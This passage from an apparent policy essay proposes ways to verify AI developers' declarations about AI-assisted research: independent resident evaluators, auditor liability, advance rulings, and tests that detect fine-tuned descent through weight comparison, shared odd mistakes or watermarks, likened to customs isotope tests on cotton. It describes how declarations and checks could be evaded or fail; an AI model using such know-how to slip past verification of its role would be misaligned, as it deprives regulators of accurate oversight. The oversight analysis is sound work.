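Resident evaluators could talk to researchers who still remember a project and attend the meetings where people choose what enters a training run. They would also need access to unreleased models, the original logs and individual survey answers. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing response as a negative one. The mistake was small, but the company had cited the survey as evidence about automated research. A signed declaration could contain the same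 sort of error without any intent to deceive.

Access would not be enough if the company could remove the important evidence from the published findings, as Anthropic did with METR's later assessment. The evaluators should be able to send an unredacted report to the regulator and to tell the public whether they agree with the company's declaration, even if their reasons have to stay secret. The regulator should choose the evaluators and set their pay, since a company might not renew the contract of an evaluator who kept finding mistakes.

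People who certify a developer's declaration should share some of the risk. According to another edition of the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*, a recent Customs rule requires brokers, who file import paperwork for clients, to verify whether a client counts as a US importer. It also widens the power to impose higher penalties on brokers. An auditor who signed a developer's declaration without opening the logs could face a similar penalty.

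Advance rulings would help with new tools. Before using a new AI system in its research, a developer could ask whether the law covers that system and which of its tasks count. The request would describe the system's scores on a standard set of research tasks, the decisions it can make and the people who supervise it. The ruling would hold only while that description remained accurate. Since developers update their systems often, it should allow minor updates but expire if the scores rise past a stated level. It should also be issued within a set time, perhaps the 30 days used in the export-control reporting procedure.

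### What tests on the finished product can show

Customs can sometimes check a claim of origin without relying on paperwork. Cotton plants take up local water, whose proportions of heavy and light oxygen and hydrogen vary with the climate. A laboratory can measure these isotopes in a shirt and compare them with cotton from known places. US officials use such tests to look for cotton from Xinjiang, a Chinese region whose goods US law presumes to involve forced labour. Forging an invoice is much easier than altering the isotopes in a shirt, although mixing cotton from several regions makes the results harder to interpret.

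Tests on a model can show that it descends from another. Developers usually start training from random weights, so models trained by separate teams end up with very different weights, even if they answer questions in similar ways. A fine-tuned model's weights normally stay close to the original's. An inspector with both sets of weights can therefore detect when a developer has fine-tuned an AI-built model and declared the result as new human work.

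If the weights are secret, the inspector can ask both models thousands of unusual questions and see whether they share more odd mistakes than unrelated models do. This evidence is weaker, because models that learned from much of the same public text may make the same mistakes. A developer can also watermark its model's writing with a hidden statistical pattern in word choice, then look for traces of that pattern in another model that may have learned from the writing. These methods would help enforce a rule about weights or training data, such as the one Mukherjee and Chang propose for copyright.

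Tests on a model's weights cannot show whether AI helped the researchers. Suppose two teams arrive at exactly the same code and data, one by hand and the other with AI agents. If they start from the same random numbers and use identical equipment, they could in principle produce identical weight files, and no test on the files could tell which team made which.

The cotton test has a similar limit, since isotopes show where the plant grew but not who sewed the shirt. An inspector can visit the factory, though, count the sewing machines and watch people use them. An AI system's suggestion may leave no trace except a log entry or a researcher's memory, so a law that counts AI-proposed ideas has to require developers to record them at the time.
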